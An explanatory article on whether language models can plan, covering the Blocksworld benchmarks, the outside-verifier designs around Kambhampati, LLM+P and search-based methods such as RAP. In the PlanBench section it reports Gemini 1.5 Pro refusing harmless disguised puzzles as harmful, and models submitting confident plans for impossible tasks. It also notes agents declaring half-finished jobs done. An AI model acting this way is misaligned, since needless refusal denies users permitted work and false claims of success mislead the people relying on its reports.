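# Whether language models can be turned into planning agents, and how they are trained for it

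## What a language model stores and what a planning agent needs

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Given the beginning of a document, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Planning, by contrast, means working out a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a desired one. Engineers now build systems in which language models choose actions for hours, writing software or operating a computer. Researchers disagree about how a text predictor comes to do this, how well it does it, and what further training it needs. Part of the disagreement comes from treating several abilities as one, when a system can have some of them without the others.

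### What next-token prediction leaves behind

A language model breaks the probability of a whole text into a chain of smaller predictions, each one conditional on everything before it:

p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, runs the network over a broad collection of text. At each token, it adjusts the weights (the numbers inside the network, also called parameters) to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. If the text reads "Dante was born in Florence" and the network gave "Florence" a probability of 1 in 100, the penalty is 4.6. At 1 in 2, it is 0.7. Grammar narrows what follows "born in" only to a place or a date, so to reduce the penalty further, the weights have to encode something about Dante.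 Over an enormous number of such predictions, the weights come to store a great deal of knowledge, which the model can use without looking anything up.

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) gave an early description of language models as stores of facts. They turned facts from existing databases into sentences with a missing word and checked whether a model ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates. BERT-large, a model with 340 million parameters, did so for 32% of some 34,000 facts from Wikidata. A conventional fact-extraction system scored 34%, but it was given the relevant sentences and generous help with matching names. On one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, BERT-large reached 74.5%.

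BERT fills a gap using the words on both sides, so its score doesn't measure next-token prediction. The best strict next-word model in the comparison scored only 18%. Petroni and colleagues also warned that BERT might have learned which names tend to occur together, without understanding the facts. For example, it rated Rome and Florence about equally as the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who was born in Florence. The test also included some knowledge about actions, with gaps like "Typing requires ___". The database's answer was "speed". BERT-large ranked "patience" first and "speed" fifth, but "patience" is about as good an answer.

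DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, has 671 billion parameters, about two thousand times as many as BERT-large. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) collects two estimates of how much each parameter can store: about 2 bits, from experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li with synthetic facts, and about 3.6 bits, from Morris and colleagues. At the lower figure, a model with 8 billion parameters can store roughly 2 gigabytes of facts. Which facts a model stores depends heavily on repetition. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), how well models recall scholarly references follows an S-shaped curve in model size and in how often a topic appears in the training text. The curve accounts for about 60% of the variation across 16 models, and larger models gain mostly on obscure topics.

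But a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article up to the point where the fact appears, then having it complete the statement or answer a question. They checked recall by asking four questions without the article, two in the direction of the original sentence and two in reverse. A fact counted as recalled only if most of the model's answers to each question were right. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models of 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third when they had to answer immediately. When models trained to reason in a chain of thought wrote out their reasoning before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the stored facts they had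 otherwise missed.

GPT-5's recall also depended on the direction of the question. It recalled 83% of the facts it held when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when the question reversed that order, but reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form. *The Future of Facts* (2026) likewise separates recall from recognition and finds that the two emerge at different points in training. These results concern encyclopedic facts, and Wikipedia is a favorable test because developers are likely to train on it. But the gap between holding a fact and producing it matters for planning, because a planner has to produce facts without being asked for them.

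### The parts of a planning task

Formally, a planning task consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T, a start state s₀ and a set of goal states G. T(s, a) = s′ means that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. T(s, a) is undefined if the preconditions of a do not hold in s. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from s₀ to a state in G, where each action's preconditions hold when it is taken. A task's horizon is the number of dependent steps it requires.

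This classical version assumes that effects are certain, that the planner has complete information about the starting state, and that nothing changes except through the planner's actions. Under these assumptions, a classical planner is a program that searches for a plan in a formal description of the task. A verifier checks a plan it is given, which is easier than finding one. It applies T step by step and can report where the plan fails.

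The standard language for such descriptions is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Its original manual, *PDDL*, describes it as a way to express the "physics" of a domain. A description consists of a domain file, which defines the types of objects, their possible relations and the available actions, and a task file, which gives the particular objects, the start state and the goal (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*).

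A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in a situation, written π(a | s). A world model is anything that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. It can be exact, like the handwritten action definitions in a PDDL file, or rough, like a person's sense of what will happen if they pull the bottom book out of a pile. The value of a state measures how promising it is for reaching the goal, for instance by the number of steps still needed.

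An agent is a system that repeatedly observes, chooses an action toward a goal and sees the result. A language model by itself only turns text into more text, so it becomes part of an agent through a harness, the software that runs the model's actions, returns the results and keeps its notes. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use "agent" only for the policy, meaning the model and the way its outputs become actions, and treat the harness as its surroundings. Most people include the harness when they talk about finished products as agents. The distinction matters because the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, and one can't tell from a success alone whether the model or the harness did the planning.

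### Three blocks

In a planning problem with three blocks, A and B stand on a table and C sits on A. A hand can move one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

The shortest plan has three steps: move C to the table, move B onto C, and move A onto B. Three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements, so a planner can try them all. (Ten blocks have almost 59 million.) The task is interesting because the goal has two halves, "A on B" and "B on C", and the obvious method of finishing one half and then the other fails.

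Suppose the planner starts with "A on B". It has to move C from A to the table before it can put A onto B. But B still has to go onto C, so the planner must take A off again, move B onto C, and put A back onto B, for five moves in all. If the planner starts with "B on C" instead, it can move B immediately, but C is still on A, which leaves A at the bottom of a pile of three. *Enabling-Condition Interactions and Finding Good Plans* (Nau, 1993) gives the resulting five-move plan as the best that early planning procedures could generate: B onto C, B back to the table, C to the table, B onto C, A onto B.

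The three-step plan interleaves the halves. Its first move clears A, which serves "A on B", its second achieves "B on C", and only then does it return to A. The value of a state makes the point in numbers. Three first moves are possible:

| First move | Part of the goal it achieves at once | Moves still needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| C to the table | none | 2 |
| C onto B | none | 3 |
| B onto C | B on C | 4 |

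The only one of the three moves that makes visible progress is also the worst, and a planner can discover this only by looking ahead.

### Knowing, planning and pursuing

*Progress Report* (Sussman, 1973) described an early case of this difficulty. HACKER, a program that wrote and repaired small programs for moving blocks, had the relevant facts, including the rule that a block needs a clear top before it can move. But when asked to build a tower of A on B on C, it wrote a program that put A on B and then tried to put B on C. Lifting B meant removing A, which HACKER had just marked as not to be disturbed, so the program halted with an error. HACKER traced the error and swapped the two steps. The repaired program works when all the blocks start on the table. If C starts on A, as in the example above, it would put B on C and then get stuck with A at the bottom of the pile. Researchers still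 call this three-block task the Sussman anomaly.

Producing a valid plan therefore takes more than knowing facts about actions. HACKER had every fact it needed about lifting and stacking, but it had no way to work out, before acting, how the steps would interfere with one another.

Pursuing a goal while results come in is a separate ability. If the hand drops B on the way to C, or somebody puts C back on A, a plan that was valid at the start no longer works. The agent has to notice the change, keep hold of the goal, and choose its next action from the new state. It also has to recognise when it has finished. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks, describe models that solve very hard reasoning problems in one go but, inside an agent loop, lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done or drift away from the goal. A model can fail in these ways even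 when it has the facts it needs and can write a good plan at the outset.

Systems other than language models can also have one of these abilities without the others. A classical planner finds the three-step plan using only the facts in a PDDL file, and it stops once it has printed the answer. A thermostat corrects a room's temperature without a plan each time someone opens a window.

People arguing over whether language models "can plan" often confuse knowing about a task, writing a valid plan for it, and responding when the plan fails. A flawless explanation of how to stack blocks is evidence that a model has the relevant knowledge. Corrêa and colleagues found that some recent models can write valid plans of more than 200 steps for newly generated tasks, which is evidence that they can plan. Such plans are much weaker evidence of how an agent built on the same model will respond when a step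 fails.

### What text prediction does not obviously supply

A language model is already close to being an agent in one respect, because the probability of the next token given the text so far has the same mathematical form as a policy. If the prompt describes the situation and the goal, the probabilities for the next words become probabilities for the next action. The same network serves as a world model when asked what the table looks like after B moves onto C, and it gives an estimate of value when asked how many moves remain. A pretrained model can produce all three kinds of output without further training, but it is much less clear that they are good.

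Next-token prediction does not obviously give a model a goal of its own. The training penalty depends on how well the model predicts what writers wrote, whatever they wanted, so a chess manual and a ransom note count equally. *Agentic Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes passive models, which give output only in response to specific input, from agents, which act with some autonomy to achieve specific goals. A prompt can state a goal, and in the training text a stated goal often precedes an account of someone pursuing it. Researchers disagree about how far learning this pattern enables a model to pursue goals itself.

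It is also unclear whether language models compare alternatives. A planner facing the three blocks would compare the possible first moves by where they lead. A language model is trained to predict which move a text would probably mention next, and that move can be a bad one. A large network may still compare options internally, since this would help it predict text by people who had compared them. It can also write the options out in a chain of thought. But the training objective does not require either, as long as the model predicts the next word correctly.

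Pretraining also gives a model no record of what followed from its own choices. The text is fixed in advance, so a wrong prediction is penalized but never changes the situation the model has to continue from. The text does contain plenty of other people's mistakes and how they turned out. A harness can feed results back into the prompt, and the model may use them well for the rest of that attempt, but Plaat and colleagues point out that learning from a prompt changes no weights. Lasting change takes further training, either on examples to imitate or by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when the attempts containing them earned more reward.

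Researchers have answered these doubts in six main ways. Some argue that a language model can propose plans and translate problems into formal language, but that a separate planner has to find the plan or a separate verifier has to check it. A second group thinks the model's stored knowledge is already a usable world model and lacks only a procedure for searching it. A third thinks a capable model needs no new training, only a stated goal, some tools and a control program that keeps it going. A fourth would train the model on demonstrations, which are full records of successful attempts, so that it learns to act as a competent agent does. A fifth favours reinforcement learning and expects the model to learn to plan from its own attempts when the successful ones are rewarded. The sixth and most sceptical group thinks text prediction is the wrong place to start and wants a different kind of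 model that learns how actions change the world.

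## The view that language models need an outside planner or verifier

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has made the fullest case for this view. He and his colleagues consider language models a good source of ideas about what to do, but they argue that nothing inside a model ensures those ideas are correct. In their view, a conventional program therefore has to either find the plan or check it.

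### The argument from retrieval

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes language models as enormous n-gram models. An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, and the simplest kind does so by counting which words followed which sequences in a body of text. For a context of 3,000 words and a vocabulary of 50,000, the table of counts would need 50,000³⁰⁰⁰ rows, almost all of them empty. Kambhampati's 2024 tutorial, *On the role of Large Language Models in Planning*, explains that a network with 175 billion weights can only approximate such a table, and that it has to treat similar sequences alike to do so. This lets it complete sentences nobody has written before. But because training rewards plausible continuations, the model can produce a plan that is plausible and still wrong.

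The second premise is that a model asked for a plan performs "approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns a stored record or nothing, a language model rebuilds something like the plans in its training text, word by word, and mixes pieces of several. Kambhampati divides planning into knowing the relevant actions and recipes, and assembling them so that the steps don't interfere with one another. Retrieval works well for the first part. A retrieved wedding plan looks fine because the training text contains many weddings and because the reader silently sorts out the clashes between steps. In the three-block Sussman anomaly, avoiding such clashes is the only difficulty.

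Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, also argue that language models don't really search for answers, because a model takes the same time to produce its next token whether the question is trivial or has no general method of solution. A program that really searched would take longer on harder questions. They also argue that calling tools lets a model act as an agent but doesn't ensure that its actions together produce the desired result.

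The third premise is that a model cannot check its own plans. Checking a plan is easier than finding one for an algorithm that actually carries out the check. But if a model retrieves its verdicts in the same way as its plans, there is no reason to expect the verdicts to be better. Kambhampati and colleagues allow one exception, for models whose training data contains corrections as well as correct answers. They conclude from these premises that something outside the model has to verify the plan.

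The step from the first premise to the second is the weakest, because a network trained to predict text may still work out a plan internally before writing it down. The argument from time is better, but it applies to single tokens, and a model that writes a chain of thought can use more tokens on a harder problem. Kambhampati and colleagues answer that step-by-step prompting or training changes the original task. That may be true, but leading models now work this way. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a given model retrieves or plans, and the group ran many.

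### Blocks under other names

If a planner works from the stated rules, renaming the actions shouldn't affect its plans. Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues tested this in 2023 in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. They used the tools of the International Planning Competition, a recurring contest for classical planners, to generate 600 tasks about stacking three to five blocks (a domain known as Blocksworld) and 200 about delivering packages by truck and airplane. Each prompt explained the actions and their preconditions, and a verifier called VAL checked the model's plan.

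GPT-4, the best model tested, produced valid plans about 12% of the time on average across the domains. Without a worked example in the prompt, it solved 210 of the 600 Blocksworld tasks and 15 of the 200 delivery tasks. Of 50 people who each tried one Blocksworld task, 39 succeeded.

The group then disguised the Blocksworld tasks. "Pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and an empty hand became "harmony", while the rules stayed the same. GPT-4 solved 1 task of 600. When random strings replaced the names, it solved none. A classical planner doesn't notice the difference. These obfuscated tasks became a standard part of PlanBench, the benchmark that the group has since run on each new generation of models. (Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to attempt the disguised tasks on the ground that an answer would be harmful, presumably because of words like "attack" and "pain".)

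The drop is strong evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar names, but names may not have been the only problem. When the prompt explained how to translate the disguised terms back into blocks, GPT-4's score with one worked example rose only from 26 to 60 out of 600, although models translate well. And when Valmeekam and colleagues re-marked the ordinary Blocksworld plans under rules that made every action possible and let no action undo another, about 39% still didn't reach the goal, so interference between steps can't explain those failures.

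In the tutorial, Kambhampati reports that all five people in a study solved a disguised task when offered a $15 bonus for success on top of a $10 fee.

Language models also did poorly in tests of self-criticism. Kambhampati and colleagues had GPT-4 solve graph-coloring problems, which require coloring each point of a network so that no two linked points match. GPT-4 was no better at checking colorings than at finding them. It did worse when it criticized and revised its answers than when it kept its first answer, because it rejected correct colorings and replaced them with wrong ones. The tutorial describes the same pattern for planning and for an arithmetic puzzle, and the results got worse with more rounds of self-criticism.

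Later work suggests that this weakness comes from a lack of training. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to judge their own answers to mathematics problems became about as good at solving the problems as models trained directly to do so. Using their self-checks at answer time also raised accuracy consistently. The result is for mathematics, not planning, but it fits the exception for models that learn from corrections and makes the third premise hard to defend as a claim about language models in general.

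### What o1 changed

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was trained to write a long private chain of thought before answering. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested it on PlanBench within about a week of its release. The table shows how many of 600 Blocksworld tasks were solved with no worked example in the prompt.

| System | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random strings |
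|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |
| Fast Downward (classical planner) | 600 | 600 | 600 |

The best model without such training, Llama 3.1 405B, had solved 376 ordinary tasks and 5 with misleading names. The group accepted that o1 couldn't have solved 224 tasks written in random strings by looking up familiar plans by name. They had called earlier models approximate retrievers, but they called o1 an "approximate reasoner". Its performance still depended heavily on the names used in a task.

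*Planning in Strawberry Fields*, a fuller study by Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), tested o1-preview on 110 Blocksworld tasks that needed 20 to 40 steps. The model's score fell to 24%, and most of the tasks it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. Valmeekam and colleagues also made 100 Blocksworld tasks impossible by adding a condition to the goal. o1-preview identified 27 as impossible, wrote a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54, and returned an empty plan for the rest. The tutorial gives an example of the same problem in an earlier model, GPT-4o. Asked to solve the three-block task without moving C, which is impossible because A lies under C, GPT-4o gave an answer anyway. o1-preview also cost $42 per hundred tasks, compared with 65 cents for GPT-4o, while Fast Downward solved each of the standard tasks in about a tenth of a second on a personal computer.

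These limits applied to o1-preview, and recent models can write valid plans of more than 200 steps. The group's remaining argument is that a high success rate doesn't guarantee that a particular plan is valid. If a model succeeds 98% of the time, a user still can't tell from that rate whether the plan in front of them is one of the other 2%, and they need to know before carrying out an irreversible action. Checking the plan itself can answer this, however the model produced it.

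### Translating the request for a classical planner

The simplest hybrid uses the model only as a translator. In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) have the model translate English into PDDL. A human expert first writes the domain file, which gives the rules for each action. The prompt then gives the model one example task in English with its PDDL version, followed by the new task, and the model writes the task file. For the three blocks, this file would list A, B and C, state that C is on A and that A and B are on the table, and give the goal as A on B and B on C. Fast Downward reads both files and searches for a plan. Finally, the model turns the plan back into English, or a robot carries it out.

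Liu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 on 20 tasks in each of seven domains. Compared with having GPT-4 write the plans itself, it raised the success rate from 30% to 90% in Blocksworld, from 0 to 100% in a robot bartender domain, and from 15% to 90% in a tire-changing domain. Neither method solved any task in a domain about painting floor tiles. Without the example in the prompt, the combined system solved no task in any domain. In one file written without the example, GPT-4 wrote "empty" where the domain file had "arm-empty" and omitted that one of the blocks was on the table. *SokoBench* (2026) uses a similar division of labor for box-pushing puzzles and adds a parser that alerts the model to malformed task files.

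Any plan that LLM+P returns is valid for the domain file and task file given to the planner. With an optimal planner and enough time, it is also the shortest. The plan is guaranteed to do what the user wants only if the expert's domain file describes the actions correctly and the model's task file matches what the user meant. If the user asks for A on B and the model writes B on A, the planner will return a valid plan that builds the wrong tower. Liu and colleagues also leave it to the surrounding system to recognize when a request is a planning task.

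### Proposing and checking

Kambhampati and colleagues think translation is too small a job for a language model. Translation also confines the system to problems that can be expressed in a classical planner's input language. In their design, LLM-Modulo, the model proposes complete plans and a set of critics checks them. Hard critics, which can be plan verifiers like VAL, simulators, or unit tests, check correctness. Soft critics judge style and preference, and a language model can be one of them. A controller gathers the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model tries again until every hard critic accepts the plan or the attempts run out.

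On the three-block task, the loop might run as follows. The model first proposes moving C to the table, A onto B, and B onto C. The verifier applies the moves one at a time and reports that the third fails because A is on top of B. The model then proposes moving B onto C and A onto B. The second move fails because C is still on A. On its third try, the model proposes moving C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. Every move is possible and the final state satisfies both parts of the goal, so the loop returns the plan. The verifier would also have accepted the five-move plan, since it checks whether a plan works, not whether a shorter one exists.

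Feedback can range from "try again" to a list of all the errors with a suggested repair. People help once per domain, to get the rules right, and once per task, to fill in anything missing from the user's request. The design deliberately keeps them out of the feedback loop because a person who knows the answer can unintentionally steer the model toward it, much as questioners unknowingly cued the horse Clever Hans, who seemed to do arithmetic but was reading their posture.

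LLM-Modulo guarantees soundness but not completeness. Every plan it returns has passed all the hard critics, but it can fail on a solvable task if the model never proposes a valid plan. This happened in the 2023 study, in which Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL on 50 tasks in each domain that it had previously failed. It then solved 41 of the Blocksworld tasks and 35 of the delivery tasks, but only 5 of the disguised Blocksworld tasks, where it had little basis for generating good plans.

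The loop works much better when a stronger model proposes the plans. With a verifier, o1-preview's score on the long Blocksworld tasks rose from 24% to 98% in seven rounds, while the cost rose from $52 to $139. Its score rose from 13% to 44% on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, and from 10% to 65% on a travel-planning benchmark. On trips through ten cities, it reached only 15.5% after four rounds, which cost $535.

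It is unclear how much of these gains came from the reasons for rejection. A system that gets ten attempts and can recognize a success will do better than one with a single attempt, even if it ignores the feedback. According to the tutorial, more detailed criticism made little difference to the models in the self-criticism tests, and generating several answers and keeping one that passed a sound verifier worked better. Valmeekam and colleagues couldn't tell how o1 used the criticism because OpenAI hid the model's reasoning.

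### Writing code to guide a search

A flawed plan can also give a classical planner a head start. In the 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a planner that starts from a rough plan and repairs it. LPG needed 8.9 search steps on average in Blocksworld when it began with GPT-4's plan and 15.8 when it began with nothing. On disguised tasks the advantage vanished. (People got no measurable benefit from the same kind of suggestion.)

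In a third design, the model writes a heuristic, which is more reusable than a plan. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) use this design in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*. The heuristic is a function h(s) that estimates how many actions separate a state s from the goal. A planner can use it in greedy best-first search, which always continues from the state with the lowest estimate.

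The three-block example shows the effect of a poor heuristic. Suppose h counts the unfinished halves of the goal. Moving B onto C lowers h to 1, while moving C to the table leaves it at 2, so the search tries the wrong move first. The only move from there is to take B off again, which leads back to the start. The search then tries the other first moves and eventually reaches the goal. The bad estimate wasted some time, but it couldn't produce an invalid plan, because the planner itself applies the action rules.

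For each domain, Corrêa and colleagues gave a model the PDDL domain file, the smallest and largest training tasks, example heuristics for two other domains, some of the planner's own code and a checklist of common mistakes. They sent the same prompt 25 times to get 25 Python functions, ran each on 99 training tasks and kept the one that solved the most. The planner then used that function for every new task in the domain, without calling the model again.

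The test tasks were far larger than the training tasks. In Blocksworld, for example, the largest test task had 488 blocks, compared with 29 in training. A simple Python planner guided by functions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote solved 373 of 720 tasks across eight domains. The same planner solved 243 with h^FF, a standard general-purpose heuristic, 214 with functions from a small 14-billion-parameter model, and 120 with no guidance. Most of DeepSeek-R1's gain over h^FF came from a few domains. Its function solved 66 Blocksworld tasks while h^FF solved 24, but it solved only 4 floor-painting tasks while h^FF solved 10, and the two were about level on Sokoban. The model-written functions beat even the much faster C++ version of h^FF. All the experiments together cost about $7 in model fees.

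Every plan found this way is valid for the PDDL description. The method doesn't guarantee a short plan, or any plan within the time limit. A function that wrongly labels a state hopeless may cause the search to discard the only route to the goal. The method also requires a correct description of the domain and the task, and enough training tasks to tell a good function from a bad one.

A model can also write a general policy, a program that solves every task in a domain without search. For Blocksworld, one policy puts all the blocks on the table and then builds the goal towers from the bottom up. Kambhampati notes in his tutorial that its plans are at most twice the optimal length, and on the three blocks it happens to give the shortest plan. But because the policy doesn't search, a mistake in the program can produce a wrong plan, so someone has to prove the program correct or run a verifier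 on each result. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, argue that the field is moving toward programs of this general kind, which a model writes once and people can verify and maintain. That would spare users the cost of calling a model for every plan.

### Finding the first error

A verifier can show where a model goes wrong as well as whether it does. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 for routes between two rooms on an 8 × 8 grid. The prompt showed the walls, but only 16% of the routes stayed on the grid and avoided the walls, and none reached the goal. DeepSeek V3 dates from 2024 and is no longer a leading model, but the experiment distinguishes breaking the given rules from failing to reach the goal, which a success rate alone does not.

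Kumar and Cohen had the model write its reasoning as a series of calls to small functions, such as one that lists the possible moves from a given square. A simulator replayed the route up to the first illegal move and ignored the rest, because an illegal move leaves no definite state from which to judge the next one. The correct output for the failed call then went into the prompt as an example. After 60 training problems, 89% of new routes were legal, and all of these reached the goal. The corrections took up about 2,000 characters. With 20,000 characters of complete worked solutions instead, only 9% of routes succeeded.

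The corrections taught the model to follow rules more than to look ahead. In Sokoban with one box, 46% of its plans were legal but only 20% reached the goal. A push can be legal and still leave the box stuck in a corner. The method also uses the simulator only in training, so new plans are not guaranteed to work.

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a recent paper Kambhampati co-wrote, keeps the verifier but uses it earlier, while a reasoning model is still thinking. At intervals, a separate copy of the model reads the unfinished chain of thought and extracts the facts that the verifier needs, such as the moves made so far in a maze, while the original model carries on. If the verifier finds an error, the system deletes what the model has written since the check, inserts the criticism and lets the model continue. Actions that would change something in the outside world have to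 wait for approval. After five failed corrections, the system reports that it has no solution.

With four attempts allowed, this method solved 97.9% of maze problems, compared with 88.8% when the same verifiers checked only finished answers. The content of the criticism did matter here, since it raised the chance of a correct answer on mazes by 33 percentage points. Bhat and colleagues treat reasoning models as able to plan but fallible, and they keep the older position's view that assurance has to come from outside the model.

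### Who writes the formal description?

The main objection to all these designs is that someone has to describe, in a form a program can use, what the actions do and what counts as success. This description takes a page for stacking blocks, but it is much harder to write for a company's refund rules or a family's holiday. Mistakes in it are serious because every guarantee depends on the description being correct, and a verifier with a wrong rule will approve wrong plans.

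Kambhampati and colleagues reply that language models can draft the description and experts can correct it, once per domain. When they adapted LLM-Modulo to travel planning, a model listed the kinds of critic the task needed, with light human supervision, and wrote working code for several of them. Bhat and colleagues offer better measurements, from a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 turned the written policy of a simulated telephone company into verifiers. These checked a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, as it handled customers' problems.

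| Checks in use | Average score over four runs |
|---|---|
| None | 32.2% |
| Rules from the written policy | 42.1% |
| Plus rules learned from a few recorded attempts | 71.1% |
| Plus a list of needed actions drawn from each request | 87.7% |

Models can evidently write useful verifiers, but the policy document alone accounts for only 10 of the 55 points gained, partly because the document was incomplete. For instance, it allowed a data top-up of "at most" 2 gigabytes where the benchmark required exactly 2, and people discovered this only by looking at what the agents had done.

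Formal proof can show that verifiers match a specification, but not that the specification matches what the company wants. In one version, the model wrote a specification in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, then the verifiers, then proofs that they matched the specification. This version scored 83.8%, and a person needed to read only the specification. Vague rules are even harder to turn into verifiers. One safety benchmark counted using tools before obtaining the necessary information as a fault, and verifiers written from such rules sometimes blocked safe actions.

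*A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025) sets a suitably strict standard for model-written descriptions. A robot's plan made from one counts as a success only if it is also valid under a reference description written beforehand. Outside a benchmark, there is usually no such reference.

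## The view that stored knowledge is a world model to be searched

An outside planner or verifier needs a description of what each action does. A second group of researchers thinks a language model already contains that description. To continue a story well, a model has to predict what happens when somebody drops a glass or unplugs a server, so it can serve as a world model. If the predictions are good enough, a model that plans badly lacks only a procedure for trying out alternative actions and comparing their predicted results.

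### Gao's proposal

The AI researcher Leo Gao made this case in an essay in 2020, the year GPT-3 appeared. Once a model has nearly perfect spelling and grammar, he argued, it can improve its predictions only by getting subtler things right, such as whether events follow as they would in reality. He therefore expected better text predictors to be better world models.

He then sketched an agent built almost entirely from questions to the model. The agent asks the model what a person could do in a given situation, and the answers become candidate actions. It also asks how many paperclips someone would end up with after a course of action, such as spending $100 on the cheapest paperclips on eBay, and uses the answer to measure success. A tree search uses these answers to compare sequences of actions. The model then breaks the chosen action into smaller steps, translates them into code or keystrokes,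 and summarizes the results to serve as the agent's memory.

Gao presented this as a thought experiment because GPT-3 predicted events too poorly for it to work. He thought the assumption most likely to be wrong was that larger models would become much better world models. *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (2023) later generalized the idea, with one language model both choosing actions and predicting their consequences.

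### How the search works

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of this kind called Reasoning via Planning, or RAP. RAP prompts the same language model in different ways to propose actions, predict the next state and help score each step. The results form a tree in which each node is a predicted state and each branch is an action. RAP builds this tree without acting in the real environment.

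The score for a step can combine the probability the model gives to the action without further reasoning, how often repeated predictions agree, and the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the step is correct. A programmer can also add a task-specific measure, such as how many of the goal's conditions are met.

Even a small problem has too many possible paths to explore them all this way, so RAP uses Monte Carlo tree search to decide where the tree should grow. Each iteration has four phases:

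1. **Selection:** The search starts at the present state and follows the most promising branches until it reaches a state it has not yet expanded.
2. **Expansion:** The model proposes several actions from that state and predicts where each one leads.
3. **Simulation:** The search continues from one of the new states, taking the action with the best immediate score each time, until it reaches the goal or a length limit.
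4. **Back-propagation:** The scores from this path update the estimates for every action along it.

During selection, the search takes the action a that maximizes

Q(s, a) + w √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s, based on the paths tried so far. N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, a) is the number of those visits in which the search took action a. The second term is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried, and w sets its size.

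This example uses the same three blocks, with C on A and B on the table. The goal is a tower of A on B on C. The numbers are invented. The model proposes at most two moves in each state, and a path ends at the goal or after four moves. A path's score is the share of the goal that holds at its end (0, 0.5 or 1). A move's Q is the average score of the paths that used it, and w is 0.5.

| Iteration | Path | Score | Q of "B onto C" first | Q of "C to the table" first |
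|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B onto C, B to the table, B onto C, B to the table | 0 | 0 | untried |
| 2 | C to the table, A onto B, C onto A, C to the table | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | C to the table, B onto C, A onto B | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

In the first iteration, the model proposes "B onto C" and "C to the table". The simulation follows "B onto C" because it immediately achieves half the goal. The only legal move from there is to take B off again, so the path goes back and forth and ends where it started.

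An untried move has an infinite bonus, so the second iteration begins with "C to the table". The simulation then puts A onto B, which again achieves half the goal. It can't put B onto C without undoing that, so it moves C onto A and back until it runs out of moves.

By the third iteration, the search has tried each first move once, so both get a bonus of 0.5 × √(ln 2 / 1), or about 0.42. The totals are 0.42 for "B onto C" and 0.92 for "C to the table". The search chooses "C to the table", then takes the branch it hasn't tried there and completes the tower. In a fourth iteration, "C to the table" would have a total of 1.12. The total for "B onto C" would rise to 0.52 even though its average is still 0, because a move's bonus grows when the search tries the other move. This lets the search return to a move that did badly at first.

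### What search added

Hao and colleagues tested RAP on Blocksworld with LLaMA-33B, a model from 2023. They counted picking up and putting down as separate steps, so the three-move plan above would have six steps.

| Method | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one written plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, any of ten written plans | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |
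| GPT-4, one written plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |

The second row shows that extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. Search let a weak model slightly outperform GPT-4, a much stronger one, on the hardest of these problems. Hao and colleagues describe a case in which both methods started with the half of the goal that blocks the other half. The written plan could not undo that choice, but RAP changed it in later iterations.

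However, RAP also relied on help from outside the model. A program used the rules of Blocksworld to list the legal moves, and another part of the score came from comparing each predicted state with the goal. With a larger model, Llama-2 70B, RAP solved 51% of the full Blocksworld set, against 5% for written plans, but only 9% of the problems that needed twelve steps. Its advantage was much smaller on school mathematics, where a state is the set of values worked out so far. RAP answered 48.6% of problems correctly after ten iterations, while a majority vote over ten ordinary answers reached 46.8%.

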